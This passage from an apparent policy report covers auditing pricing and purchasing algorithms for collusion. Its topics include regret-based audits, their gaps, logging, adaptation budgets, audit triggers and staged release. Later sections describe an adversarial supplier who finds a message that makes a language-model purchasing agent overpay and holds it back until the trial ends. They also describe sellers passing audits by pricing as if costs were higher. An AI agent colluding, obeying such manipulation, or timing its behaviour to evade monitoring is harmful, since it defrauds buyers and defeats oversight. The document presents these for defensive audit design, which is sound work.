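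An audit based on ordinary regret can miss prices above the competitive level even when no seller has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) studies a common family of learning algorithms that almost never post a price if another would clearly have earned more in total so far. A competitor's prices affect those totals, and the paper constructs a market in which the competitor uses this to lead the algorithm to prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could at any competitive equilibrium, yet the ordinary regret of both shrinks to zero.

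Two sellers can't keep prices high if both have vanishing calibrated regret. A competitor can still lead one such seller to high prices, but the competitor's own calibrated regret then stays high. The regulator therefore has to audit every seller, because the one with high regret may not be the one whose algorithm first attracted attention.

### What the seller records and for how long

For each round, the seller must record the probability it gave to every price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. The probabilities let the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned. If the algorithm posts 0.60 with 5 percent probability and makes a sale at that price, the auditor counts 20 sales at 0.60. In rounds with any other price, the auditor counts none. The average over many rounds is correct, although single estimates are very noisy.

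The original audit requires the seller to give every price some chance in every round. The number of rounds that is enough for a reliable verdict is

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k p̄*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

where *k* is the number of price levels, *p̄* the highest price, *r* the target regret, α the allowed error rate and π the smallest probability the seller gives to any price. A seller with regret below *r* then passes, and one with regret above 2*r* fails, each with probability at least 1 − α. Halving the target quadruples the number of rounds. Rarely tried prices are also expensive, because each sale at such a price has to stand for many.

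With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, an error rate of 5 percent and a smallest probability of 1 percent, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. A shop with a million sales a day would need over 18 years. Even then, the seller with the two prices might pass, because its calibrated regret is only about 0.02. The formula's number is guaranteed to be enough, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Still, the 2025 paper acknowledges that the requirement is large and that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless suggests making low calibrated regret a legal requirement for pricing algorithms.

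The 2025 version also lets sellers avoid some prices. For a price the seller never posts, the auditor assumes the highest demand consistent with the data. For example, if a shop charges 2.99 but never 3.00, the auditor assumes that 3.00 would have sold just as well. The seller passes only if its regret is low even under this pessimistic assumption.

### Gaps in the pricing audit

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller's regret smallest. A seller can therefore pass by pricing as if its costs were higher than they are. If a competitor charges 0.65 in the market above, the most profitable price is about 0.52 for a seller with a cost of 0.10 and about 0.62 for one with a cost of 0.30. A price of 0.60 is suspicious if the seller's cost is 0.10, but it is nearly ideal if the cost is 0.30.

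Hartline and colleagues found that this can happen without anyone entering a false cost. They let two simple learning algorithms compete for a million rounds, and in most runs the prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating the seller's business to narrow the range of plausible costs. If a third party supplies the algorithm, the regulator could also require that supplier to log the cost each seller enters.

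Auditing agents one at a time can also miss coordination between them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an auction between two bidders. If their bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3. If the bids are always identical, it averages only 1/2, so the auctioneer earns a quarter less, although the distribution of each bidder's bids is unchanged. Calibrated regret may also miss this coordination if honest bids are noisy. In tests with 20 language models, the unexplained parts of two agents' bids had a correlation of 0.053 when the agents were built on the same model and almost none when they were built on different models. This correlation is weak, but a regulator should still record which model each agent uses.

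If a pricing agent doesn't learn after release, the auditor can look for collusion in advance. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) queries frozen pricing rules and maps which prices follow which. Some features of these maps, such as a state that lies on many of the paths between other states, correlate strongly with collusive profits. The maps are out of date once the agents start learning again.

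### What to build in before release

An auditor can't reconstruct action probabilities afterward, so the agent has to log them as it acts. Language models that reason before choosing can't supply these probabilities directly. A developer could instead have the model assign a probability to each of, say, ten offers, then have ordinary code draw one offer and log the probabilities and the result. This would also avoid the trouble language models have with choosing randomly.

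The limits on adaptation have to be enforced outside the part of the agent that learns. For example, the purchasing agent could be free to change its opening offers and how fast it concedes, as long as its offers exceed the cautious strategy's by no more than $500 a month in total. Ordinary code would track that total, and the agent could not edit or reset it or raise the limit. Because the price cap still applies, this works even though nobody can calculate the agent's exploitability.

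Every version of the agent needs its own number and a stored copy of its weights, instructions, tools and memory. Without the stored memory, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure, and restoring an earlier version may not remove what an opponent taught the agent.

The owner and the auditor should also agree in advance on what will trigger a new audit, because an owner making money from the agent will be tempted to explain away a warning.

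| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or tools | Repeat the tests and train new opponents against the new version |
| The adaptation budget runs out | Return to the cautious strategy and review the log |
| The average price is above the level in the audit claim, with 95 percent confidence | Stop learning and repeat the audit |
| One supplier's prices rise well above the others' | Replay that supplier's negotiations from the stored memory |
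| Suppliers start using a new kind of agent | Test against that agent before raising any limits |

The firm will check prices every day, so it should use a confidence sequence for the third trigger. It needs the fourth trigger because a single supplier who exploits the agent barely changes the overall average.

### Staged release

A staged release lets the firm learn about real opponents at limited cost. The firm starts with a few suppliers and low limits, and extends both if the results are good. Suppose ten suppliers each sell the agent 20 widgets in separate negotiations. With a price cap of $90, the firm can spend at most $18,000. If none of the 200 negotiations fails, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate with these suppliers is about 1.5 percent. If the agent learns during the trial, the firm should also test the updated version before releasing it more widely.

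Opponents can undermine a trial by waiting until it ends to exploit the agent. Suppose a supplier has found a message that gets the agent to pay $25 more per widget. Using it in all 20 trial purchases would earn the supplier $500 and might lead the firm to withdraw the agent. If the supplier instead behaves well until the firm orders 2,000 widgets a year with little supervision, the same message could earn $50,000 a year. A clean trial is therefore weak evidence about suppliers who expect much larger orders later. A longer trial doesn't help much if suppliers can tell when it ends.

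Waiting to overcharge becomes less attractive to the supplier if supervision stays as tight as it was in the trial. If the firm always stops the overcharging after ten bad purchases, the supplier can earn only $250 from it, whether it starts in the first week or the third year. The supplier can earn more if the firm orders more expensive goods or checks less often, so the firm should detect overcharging faster each time it raises the limits. The firm can also avoid announcing when a stage ends and keep reviewing a random sample of negotiations with every supplier.

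The poker agent with the 0.15 budget also faced opponents who played the equilibrium strategy for the first 400 of 800 hands and then began to deviate. The agent had detected no weakness by then, so it was still playing its own equilibrium strategy, and the opponents' play in the first half had not loosened its limits.
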